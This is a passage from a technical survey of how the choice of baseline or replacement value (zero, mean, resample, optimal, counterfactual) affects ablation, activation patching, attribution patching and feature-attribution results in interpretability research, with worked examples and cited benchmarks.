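| Mean | The component's average activation over a set of prompts | Fixed value |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | Fixed value |
| Resample | The activation on another prompt, drawn at random | Marginal draws |
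| Matched counterfactual | The activation on an edited copy of the same prompt | Depends on the prompt |

The most studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, does this well. A matched counterfactual changes only the names, so the replacement activation still reflects the sentence's structure but no longer indicates who received the apple.

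Papers use the names of these methods differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines resample ablation as taking the value from a matched counterfactual, while Li and Janson reserve the term for values taken from random prompts. The set of prompts also matters because, as Miller and colleagues note, mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the set. If every prompt is an IOI sentence, they do not remove the information that a name should come next.

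Zero has no special meaning for most components. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's activation into its average and its deviation from that average on a given prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so they have nearly the same effect when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in grammatical accuracy that the two methods cause. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five language models with tiny average activations, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero.

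### The argument for resampling

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by replacing the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change. The causal scrubbing paper favors resampling over zeros and means, partly because a component may never produce those values. If its activations form two clusters, for example, their mean lies in the empty space between them.

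They also think such values can affect measured performance arbitrarily. Suppose a regression model happens to give larger answers when a component is set to its mean, a value that never occurred in training. Mean ablation then increases the errors on cases where the model usually guesses too high, which makes the component look useful, and reduces them on cases where it usually guesses too low. The component may be irrelevant in both kinds of case.

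Their last objection is that setting a component to zero can activate its backup. A model trained with dropout, which switches off random components during training, may normally rely on component B and use C only when B is off. Setting B to zero then activates C, so performance barely falls and B seems irrelevant. Resampling instead gives B a plausible but wrong value, so C stays inactive and performance drops.

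These are good reasons to resample when testing whether a component is irrelevant, since an irrelevant component could take any of its usual values without changing the result. But resampling can also take the network off distribution, because the new activation may be inconsistent with the others. In the backup example, zero ablation correctly shows that the model can work without B, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses B.

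### The output at the mean and the mean output

Some researchers see mean ablation only as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. Others reply that it saves no compute, since either method takes one run of the model, and that resampling pushes the model toward one particular wrong answer. Part of this disagreement is about how many draws to take. A single draw estimates the average output without bias but with a lot of noise. Mean ablation avoids this noise but is biased when f is nonlinear.

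Suppose a head's activation is a single number a, which is −2 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, which includes the prompt being explained. If the later layers compute |a|, the output is 2 on every prompt. Resampling the activation therefore leaves the average output at 2, and the score is 0. Replacing the activation with its mean, 0, makes the output 0 and the score 2. Mean ablation gives a nonzero score here only because it uses a value that the head never produces.

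With a ReLU, max(0, a), the average output is 1 and the output at the mean is 0, so averaging over resamples gives a score of 1 and mean ablation gives a score of 2. A single draw gives either 0 or 2. Mean ablation is therefore a poor approximation in both cases, but it can still be the right choice for someone who wants to know what the model does with a fixed, typical activation.

Most experiments inside networks average a loss instead of the output, which penalizes resampling more heavily. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that uses one component to distinguish two inputs. Without any information from that component, a sensible model would give each class a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Li and Janson call this effect deletion. If we insert the activation from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong class and the loss is infinite. They call this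 spoofing, because the replacement inserts false information. The single-input score for a probability is much less sensitive to spoofing, since it averages the outputs before comparing them with the original.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could perform a task without the component. They replace its activation on every prompt with the same constant

a* = argmin_a E_x[L(f(a, x_-i), f(x))],

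where f now stands for the model's full output probabilities and x ranges over the prompts of the task. The loss L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. There is no formula for a*, so they start at the mean activation and improve the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement drawn independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the replacement is a. If we draw the replacement from a distribution Q, the expected loss is the average of g over Q, which cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*). This covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not matched counterfactuals, which depend on the prompt and may contain useful information about it.

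For the head with activations of −2 and 2, we can find the constant by hand if the loss is the squared change in output:

| Later computation | Mean ablation, average loss | Resampling, average loss | Optimal ablation, average loss | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| \|a\| | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 or 2 |
| max(0, a) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the linear case, the mean is the optimal constant and resampling doubles the loss, because the replacement varies as much as the original. In all three cases, the output depends only on the replaced value, so the optimal constant produces exactly the average output over draws and gives the same score as full resampling. In a real network, one constant usually cannot match the average output on every prompt.

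Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI by ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small separately:

| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median) | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

They attribute the extra loss of the zero, resample and mean methods to spoofing. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss of these methods by definition, so the low percentages show how large the gap is but don't show that the optimal loss measures importance better. The rank correlation is more informative, provided that the matched counterfactual is a good standard for this task.

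One test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL replaced the tokens that name the subject with an optimal constant instead of noisy versions of those tokens, then restored the original activations of five adjacent attention layers at a time. At the last token, the best group recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability of the right answer, compared with a peak of 20.2 percent with noise. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7 percent on average, compared with 7.0 percent with noise. The optimal constant therefore gave a sharper, though not necessarily more accurate, map of where the model retrieves the fact.

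A constant tuned to a task can also carry information about the task as a whole. If 90 percent of the answers are "yes", the best constant may push the model toward "yes", much as the average prediction serves as a neutral level. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may also activate mechanisms the model does not normally use. They consider this unlikely in complex tasks because redundant mechanisms would waste capacity, but the risk is real, since GPT-2 small has backup heads for IOI itself.

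### Early comparisons

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restore activations instead of ablating them. They run the model on a corrupted prompt, then restore one component's original activation to measure how much of the right answer it recovers. This can give different results from ablation. For example, two switches may both be on when either alone is enough to produce an output of 1. Ablating one changes nothing, but restoring one after switching both off recovers the whole output.

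"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" compares two ways of corrupting the prompt: adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, and swapping in similar tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring the original MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompt was corrupted with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped tokens. Across various settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

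Zhang and Nanda used 500 IOI prompts with GPT-2 small to look for 13 heads that earlier researchers had identified. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, adding noise and swapping tokens each found six of the 13, but not the same six. Noise also made a head that helps with the task look harmful. They recommend swapping tokens because it keeps the prompt realistic, though they call their evidence about off-distribution behavior tentative. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, another language model, swapping tokens rather than adding noise gave the sharper peak.

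Miller and colleagues studied circuits, which are sets of components and connections thought to produce a behavior. Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the percentage of the logit difference that remains, called faithfulness. Because this test replaces many activations at once, its result can't be worked out from the scores of single components.

The test also depends on choices other than the replacement value, such as whether to replace whole components or single edges, and whether to do so at every token. Miller and colleagues list six such choices and find that seven earlier studies each used a different combination. The IOI circuit, for example, consists of edges, but its discoverers tested it by replacing whole components. When Miller and colleagues tested this circuit and two others in different ways, small changes in method often gave very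 different faithfulness scores. They conclude that the ablation helps define the task a circuit has to perform, so there may be no single correct choice.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, searched for circuits with three kinds of ablation. They judged each circuit by how far its behavior was from the full model's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. They also trained a model with a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked its true edges above the others:

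| Ablation used in the search | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Matched counterfactuals did best in the first three columns, but the tests in those columns also used matched counterfactuals. Mueller and colleagues recognize that this overlap gives matched counterfactuals an advantage. In the last column, which has no such overlap, matched counterfactuals did slightly worse than the alternatives. That column covers only one model and the difference is small, so the benchmark does not settle which ablation is best. The benchmark is also a limited test of optimal ablation, because the constants were not learned together with the circuit.

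The choice of baseline seems to matter more when researchers keep a circuit and ablate the rest than when they remove the circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when the researchers removed the important components. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with resampling. The higher figure does not make zeros the better baseline, because much of what the model normally writes pushes away from the predicted token, and zeroing it helps the prediction whether or not the circuit is right.

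Small effects are especially sensitive to the choice of baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs from which the researchers had extracted them. With resampling, this difference was statistically significant in every model. With mean ablation it was significant in none, and with zeros there was no difference. However, zeroing 71 to 95 percent of the edges left the larger models with an accuracy below 0.4 percent, so that test could hardly have detected an advantage.

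The choice of prompts that supply the replacements can matter as much as the type of ablation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) stored each prompt several times in a row with different answer labels. It first took resampled activations from the next prompt in the list and, for mean ablation, averaged over all the label sets. Matching the labels reversed one result, and for one model the circuit's score on prompts with symbols as labels fell from +0.49 to −0.28.

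Sparse autoencoders require similar care. They re-express activations as a large number of features, most of them zero on any given token, so resampling all values turns on features that were off. For GPT-2, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found 4 percent overlap among the 50 top-ranked features when resampling all values, and 83 percent when resampling only positive values and leaving zeros alone.

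A better replacement also cannot fix a score that misses backups because it comes from ablating one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well rankings place the IOI backup heads of GPT-2 small above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. A ranking based on ablating heads in combination scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement tested. For finding these backup heads, the choice of which other heads to ablate mattered much more than the choice of replacement.

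### Attribution patching

Exact replacement takes a separate run of the model for each component. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, so testing each one on many prompts takes a lot of computation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives of the output in every activation. It uses only the first-order Taylor term, so the estimated change in output is

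∇_i f(x) · (z − x_i),

where ∇_i f(x) is the vector of derivatives in the component's activation. Like any first-order term, it gives the same result for mean ablation as for full resampling.

The estimates can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of only 0.27 between estimated and exact effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which the researchers took to mean that the method makes effects look twice as large as they are. But an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, a slope so close to the correlation means that the estimated and exact effects have nearly the same spread, so the low slope reflects scatter more than systematic doubling.

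One source of error is saturation in attention. A head divides its attention among tokens with a softmax, which for two tokens is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Suppose that the difference is 6 and the replacement makes it −6. The attention to the first token falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at 6 is nearly flat:

| Method | Estimated change in attention |
|---|---|
| First-order term | −0.03 |
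| First- and second-order terms | −0.21 |
| Five smaller steps with both terms | −0.99 |
| Exact | −0.995 |

*AtP* (2024) deals with this by recomputing the softmax exactly and approximating only the rest of the network linearly. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope at several points between the original activation and its replacement. *RelP* (2025) needs little compute, like attribution patching, but replaces the derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes shares of the output backward through the network.

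Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that correcting one nonlinearity is not enough because most of the error comes from the layers after the replaced component. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as a component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. They therefore add the second-order term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass, and if necessary divide the replacement into smaller steps. The errors below are for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

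| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

In Pythia, the replacement is so far from the original activation that a single second-order step overshoots and doubles the error. With enough steps, both multi-step methods should converge to the exact effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change in output. For Gemma, in the last row, they agree closely with each other but are still about 40 percent off, so more steps would probably not help much. Part of the error may come from something other than curvature.

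To decide which estimates to correct, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order term. In the attention example this ratio is about 6, far above their warning level of 0.3. On Pythia, that level flagged 40 percent of components, including 89 percent of those with errors above 50 percent, though only 36 percent of the flagged components had such errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead measures a few effects exactly and learns from them how to correct the rest.

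More accurate estimates of single-edge effects do not always lead to better circuits. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the best method overall was a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients. Exact replacement of each edge scored 0.49 on IOI with Qwen-2.5, much worse than the 0.15 of plain attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran the slow exact method on fewer examples, or because the effects of single edges don't predict what happens when many change together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

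### Attributing one layer to another

Researchers at Apollo Research wanted to measure how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in a later layer, in order to divide a network into modules. They chose integrated gradients, with a baseline activation in place of a baseline input. The only methods that meet four standard requirements, including completeness, are those that add up derivatives along a path from the baseline to the actual activation, or average over several such paths. To choose among the paths, the researchers also required that the result make sense in any coordinate system.

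They need this because a hidden layer often has no natural axes. We can describe two activations a and b equally well by their sum s = a + b and their difference d = a − b. Take the function s·d², with a baseline of a = b = 0 and actual activations of a = b = 1. Since d is 0 at both points, it should get no credit. But if we change a first and then b, d rises to 1 and returns to 0, accumulating an attribution of −2/3. Changing b first also gives −2/3, so averaging the two orders doesn't help. On the straight line between the two points, d stays at 0 and gets no attribution. The Apollo researchers give a proof sketch that only the straight line satisfies all five requirements.

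This argument determines the path but not its starting point, the baseline, which they say they have no principled way to choose. Setting every layer's baseline to zero, which seems natural, can be inconsistent across layers, because a sigmoid unit turns an input of 0 into 0.5. Using each layer's mean can be inconsistent too. If a first-layer activation a is −2 or 2 with equal probability and the next layer computes max(0, a), the means of the two layers are 0 and 1, but the second layer outputs 0 when a is at its mean. When a is 2, the attribution from the first layer is 2 − 0 = 2, while the second layer's activation is only 1 above its own mean.

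One way to make the layers consistent is to take all the baseline activations from a single run on a reference prompt, as a matched counterfactual does. Another is to compute attributions for many baseline runs and average them. In the example, the attributions from baselines of −2 and 2 are 2 and 0, and their average is 1, which matches the second layer's distance from its mean. Averaging works in general because the average output of one layer is the mean activation of the next. It takes more computation than using a single run, but it doesn't require choosing one neutral activation.

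Critics of integrated gradients make a more basic objection, that completeness is not worth requiring. They see no reason to care about the derivative at a baseline the network may never produce, and they doubt that any sensible method can make attributions add up. Defenders reply that attributions need some normalization to be comparable, and that integrated gradients can be faster than ablation for measuring every connection between two layers, although ablation is faster for a single connection.

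Any complete method that treats the two switches alike gives each a half, while ablation gives each zero. Someone deciding which components to remove needs the zeros, but they would mislead someone looking for everything that can produce the output. Apollo's own use doesn't depend much on completeness. To get one number per connection, the researchers take the root mean square of the attributions over many prompts so that positive and negative values don't cancel, and they acknowledge that the resulting numbers no longer add up to the output.

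## How much the baseline changes the result, and what tests can settle

We can measure how much the baseline matters by changing it while keeping the model, method and cases the same. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet18. Their baselines were a black image, an image with the mean value in each color channel, and a blurred copy of the photograph.

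Their measure, DiffID, is the model's average confidence during an insertion test minus its average confidence during a deletion test. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph, most important first. The insertion test starts without the pixels and adds them in the same order. With a good ranking, confidence falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, so a higher DiffID is better.

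| Method | Black baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The two variants also go from the baseline to the photograph, but not in a straight line. The guided version first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. The spectral version, which Kim and colleagues propose, adds coarse structure before fine detail.

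Switching from a black baseline to a blurred one nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients. The choice of baseline also changes how the methods rank. The guided version is the best of the three with the mean baseline and the worst with the blurred one.

A new method can therefore look better than it is because of the baseline used in the method it is compared with. The spectral version scores 0.189 higher than ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline but only 0.010 higher with a blurred one, so a user could get most of the improvement by keeping the old method and changing its baseline. The same applies to Blur integrated gradients, which starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, it scored 0.312 and ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.159, but the difference almost disappears when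 the ordinary method uses a blurred baseline.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the spectral version is robust to the choice of baseline, because its score varies by only 0.03. But two very different rankings can get the same score, so the attributions may vary more than the score does. The output scale mattered more than the baseline for this method. Explaining the raw class score instead of the probability lowered DiffID by 0.129 on average across three datasets and three networks.

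### Stable averages

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, found much less sensitivity to the baseline. They trained a network to distinguish 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy people using EEGs, which recorded electrical activity at 19 points on the scalp. They then ranked the 19 channels by integrated gradients with two different baselines, and they report that the rankings agreed closely in all five rounds of cross-validation. One baseline was a signal of zeros. They describe the other inconsistently, as random noise with the mean and variance of the training data in the methods section and as a baseline specific to each person in the results section.

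If the second baseline was noise, close agreement is expected. Šarčević and Frid had standardized every channel, so zero was already each channel's average, and the noise varied around that average. They also averaged absolute attributions over time, recordings and people, which hides differences between single cases. In Hentschel's experiments, realistic baselines also agreed closely on average importance but less closely on single cases.

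The EEG study also shows how easily we can mistake an effect of the baseline for an effect of the method. The channel ranking from integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from the permutation test. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods. Šarčević and Frid explain this by the different assumptions behind Shapley values. But they also used a different baseline for DeepSHAP, 40 segments of real recordings, and applied it to a different selection of cases. The baseline is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the permutation test also takes its replacements from real recordings. Running integrated gradients with the same 40 segments on the same cases would separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of the method.

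### One network, several maps

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, chose the Lorenz system, which is small enough to plot completely. Its three equations, from 1963, produce chaotic motion along a path with two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. The researchers trained a network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly, and mapped each variable's importance across the two lobes.

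When the baseline for integrated gradients was the average state, the map showed about equal importance in the two lobes. When the baseline was an extreme state at the far left, importance was close to zero near that state and grew toward the right lobe. Higgs and colleagues stress that neither map is wrong, and that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the baseline.

They also computed Shapley values with a baseline of real states close to the explained one. The map resembled one of the network's slopes, with high values where a small change can send the path into the other lobe. They interpret Shapley values with this baseline as measuring how the forecast responds to small, realistic changes. However, the Taylor expansion shows that the slope cancels when the baseline is centered on the explained input, which leaves mostly curvature. Slope and curvature are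 probably both large where the lobes meet, which would explain the resemblance, but we shouldn't expect it in other systems.

An earlier climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023), which Higgs and colleagues review, shows how the baseline can change a scientific conclusion. A network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of that year's temperatures:

| Baseline | Question | Regions with high attributions |
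|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Why 15.4°C and not 0°C? | Broad areas of the tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Land and midlatitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler than 2025, by 0.3°C? | None; all attributions were small |

Integrated gradients and a Shapley-based method gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method in this case. Haug and colleagues reported in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) that attributions for tabular data are also sensitive to the baseline.

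### What carries over to a single input

All of these comparisons vary the baseline of integrated gradients or Shapley values. The EEG study also included two methods that replace data in a single channel, but they differ in more than their baselines. One sets a quarter of a second of the channel to zero, and the other replaces the whole channel with a real recording.

For the single-input score, we can work out the effect of the baseline directly. If we switch from Q to Q′, the term f(x) cancels and the score changes by

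A_i(Q′) − A_i(Q) = E_Q[f(z, x_-i)] − E_Q′[f(z, x_-i)].

If input i does not interact with the others, a new baseline shifts its score by the same amount in every case, so the cases keep their order. But the shift differs between inputs, so the most important input in a particular case can change. The shift can also change the sign of a score.

When inputs interact, changing the baseline can shift an input's score by different amounts in different cases. In the running example, f(x, y) = x² + xy, switching from a baseline of 0 to a baseline of 1 lowers the score of x by 1 + y, which is 3 when y is 2 and 6 when y is 5. Switching from a baseline fixed at 1 to marginal draws lowers it by 4 in every case, because that switch affects only the x² term.

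The numbers from the image experiments do not apply to replacing a single pixel. Integrated gradients replaces the whole photograph, and a network's output for a black image can be very different from its output for a blurred one. Replacing a single pixel hardly changes the output, whichever baseline we choose, but the choice can still make a large relative difference to the pixel's score. If the output is nearly linear in a pixel of brightness 100, the pixel's score is about 100 times the slope with a black baseline and about −20 times the slope with a baseline of 120.

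### When the test shares the baseline

A deletion test has to put something in place of the inputs it removes, so it has a baseline of its own. Take a model that adds two inputs, f = x₁ + x₂, at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, where the output is 8. Suppose that their means are 4 and 0. With a baseline of zero, the scores are 5 and 3, so x₁ ranks first. With a baseline of the means, they are 1 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. The table shows the output after removing the top-ranked input, where lower is better:

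| Baseline for the scores | Test fills in zeros | Test fills in means |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (removes x₁ first) | 3 | 7 |
| Means (removes x₂ first) | 5 | 5 |

Each baseline does best on the removal test that replaces inputs with that baseline's values. This is guaranteed for a model without interactions between inputs, because replacing an input lowers the output by exactly its score, so replacing the highest-scoring inputs first lowers the output fastest. With interactions, it is guaranteed only for the first input replaced, because the single-input score with a fixed baseline is defined as the drop in output when only that input is replaced.

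*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reported signs in 2020 that a baseline scores better when the test replaces pixels in a similar way. Sturmfels and colleagues computed integrated gradients with several baselines for 1,000 correctly classified photographs, then replaced the pixels ranked most important with mean values or blurred ones. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test also blurred the pixels. They wondered whether a random noise baseline would do better if the test filled in noise.

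Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise beat most of the others. That result is more informative because the tests filled in neither training images nor noise. A useful benchmark would therefore test every baseline with every kind of replacement and give most weight to the results where the baseline and the replacement differ. It would also have to account for computation, because Sturmfels and colleagues gave each baseline 500 samples, although distributions need more samples than a constant color does.

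They also tried replacing a box around the center of mass of each attribution map, because neighboring pixels reveal much of what a single removed pixel showed. In this test, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. Objects are usually in the middle of a photograph, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place.

### Deletion and insertion can disagree

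Even with the replacement value settled, the direction of the test matters. Suppose a model returns 1 if switch a or switch b is on, plus 0.5 if switch c is on. All three are on and the baseline is off. The table adds up the outputs after one and two steps, leaving out the start and end, which are the same for every order:

| Order of importance | Deletion total (lower is better) | Insertion total (higher is better) |
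|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| a, c, b | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| c, a, b | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |

The order a, c, b is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. DiffID, the difference between the two totals, is zero for every order. The single-input scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, so they put c first, which does well in the deletion test and badly in the insertion test.

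Similar disagreements occur in real networks. For the VGG16 classifier on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues report that Blur integrated gradients did better than the spectral version at deletion (0.029 against 0.037) but worse at insertion (0.355 against 0.411). Deletion is the more relevant test for finding the parts of an image that the prediction needs, and insertion for finding a small part that is enough to produce it.

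In both tests, the network also receives images unlike any in its training data. If its confidence falls, we can't tell whether the removed pixels mattered or the network merely reacted to an unfamiliar image.

### Retraining the model

One remedy is the ROAR test ("remove and retrain"), which replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every image of a dataset with mean values, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new network can learn that the replacement values carry no information, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. Kim and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When they replaced the half of the pixels that the spectral method ranked highest, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, the largest drop for any method. But each method used its usual baseline, so the result doesn't show how much the baseline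 contributed.

Retraining also changes the question from what the original model uses to what the data contain. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model that uses only one of two highly correlated inputs. An attribution can correctly identify that input, but performance drops little after it is removed and the model is retrained, because the retrained model uses the other input.

The test can even favor an attribution that credits an unused input. Suppose that s and t are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is 3s + t. The data record s twice, as x₁ and x₂, and t once, as x₃. The model is 3x₁ + x₃. We rank the inputs by their average absolute attribution, remove the top two everywhere and retrain:

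| Attribution | Relative importance of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Input left after removal | Variance the new model can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 3, 0, 1 | x₂ | 90% |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | x₃ | 10% |

The conditional values do much better, although the model never uses x₂. That result is right if we want to know where the information is in the data, but not if we want to know what the model depends on. The single-input score with marginal draws gives the same result as the first row. With conditional draws it does no better, because x₁ and x₂ determine each other and so both score zero. x₃ is therefore removed first, and one copy of s remains.

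The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. If a method marks the outline of a bird and the test paints those pixels gray, a gray bird is still visible, and a retrained network can learn to recognize it. The ROAD test reduces this leak by filling gaps with values estimated from the surrounding image, and it does not retrain the network. The spectral version also had the best overall ROAD score on all three networks that Kim and colleagues tested. Agreement between tests with different weaknesses is better evidence than any one test, but here it supports the combination of a method and its usual baseline.

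### Models with known effects

We can avoid some of these problems by building a case where we know what the model uses. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, each image of a handwritten digit has a patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images is more than 99 percent accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirms that the network relies heavily on it. Expected gradients with training images as the baseline highlights the patch. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, outlines the digit instead, and someone judging by eye would probably prefer the edge detector.

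A planted patch can also rule out a baseline. The patch is black for the digit 0, so a black baseline gives the patch no attribution even though the network depends on it. A white baseline fails for the digit 9, where the patch is white. Marginal draws of the whole patch avoid both failures because about nine in ten draws come from a different digit.

Known effects are harder to use for deciding how large an attribution should be. Mamalakis and colleagues built a benchmark in 2022 from a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so that they would know each input's contribution. But a sum determines each contribution only up to a constant. For example, if the model is x² + y, with x = 3 and y = 2, we can say that x contributes 9, or rewrite the model as (x² − 5) + (y + 5) and say that x contributes 4. The correct answer is 9 with a baseline of zero, and 4 with marginal draws from the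 running data, where x² averages 5. Treating only one of these answers as correct therefore means choosing a baseline. A sum of separate functions also has no interactions, so it can't test how methods divide them.

Higgs and colleagues computed the true slopes from the Lorenz equations, without the network, and built three reference answers from them: the slopes themselves, the slopes multiplied by the state, and the slopes accumulated along a line from a baseline. Each family of methods agreed best with the reference built by its own formula. For the two families of attribution methods, attribution sizes generally correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's reference. Even complete knowledge of the system is therefore not enough to choose a baseline, because the third reference needs one too.

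Comparing the explanations with the equations tests whether the network has learned the system. They agreed least in the calm parts of the lobes, where the forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong slopes. An attribution may describe such a network correctly but still be misleading about the weather.

### Counting principles

Deng and colleagues (2021) propose that a good attribution should have a low approximation error, assign each Taylor term to the right inputs and use an unbiased baseline. They report that methods that follow more of these principles perform better on handwritten digits and ImageNet.

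Deng and colleagues' principle for baselines has two parts that are hard to satisfy together. All inputs should be about equally far from their baseline values, and the output should be much lower at the baseline. They admit that adding the same constant to every pixel satisfies the first part but usually doesn't change the output. They suggest small random noise instead, but that barely changes most networks' output either.

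Counting the principles each method satisfies also can't show that the baseline is responsible for better performance, since the methods differ in many other ways. The framework would allow a fairer test because it covers integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT, each in one version with a single baseline and another averaged over many. Comparing the two versions of each method would isolate the effect of the baseline, although the result would still depend on the values the test fills in for removed inputs.

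The count depends on the expansion point, because that choice decided whether occlusion passed the test for low approximation error. Occlusion would perform the same on a benchmark either way, so at least part of the correlation depends on a choice unrelated to how the method works.

### An impossibility theorem

Attributions can't reliably answer some questions, whichever baseline we choose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) for methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, the method can attribute each function separately. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

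Suppose a rule uses only the attributions to decide whether the output rises when an input increases slightly. The rule has one worst-case rate of correct answers among models where the output does rise, and another among models where it does not. The theorem implies that these two rates sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

We can see why by adding a term to the running example:

f(x, y) = x² + xy + c·(x − 3)(x + 1)/4.

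The new term is zero at x = 3, and its average is also zero when x has mean 1 and variance 4. It therefore leaves both the output and the average output unchanged, but it adds c to the slope in x at the explained input. With y = 2:

| c | Model as a function of x | Output at x = 3 | Average output, marginal draws | Score of x | Slope at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x² + 2x | 15 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
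| −8 | −x² + 6x + 6 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| −16 | −3x² + 10x + 12 | 15 | 7 | 8 | −8 |

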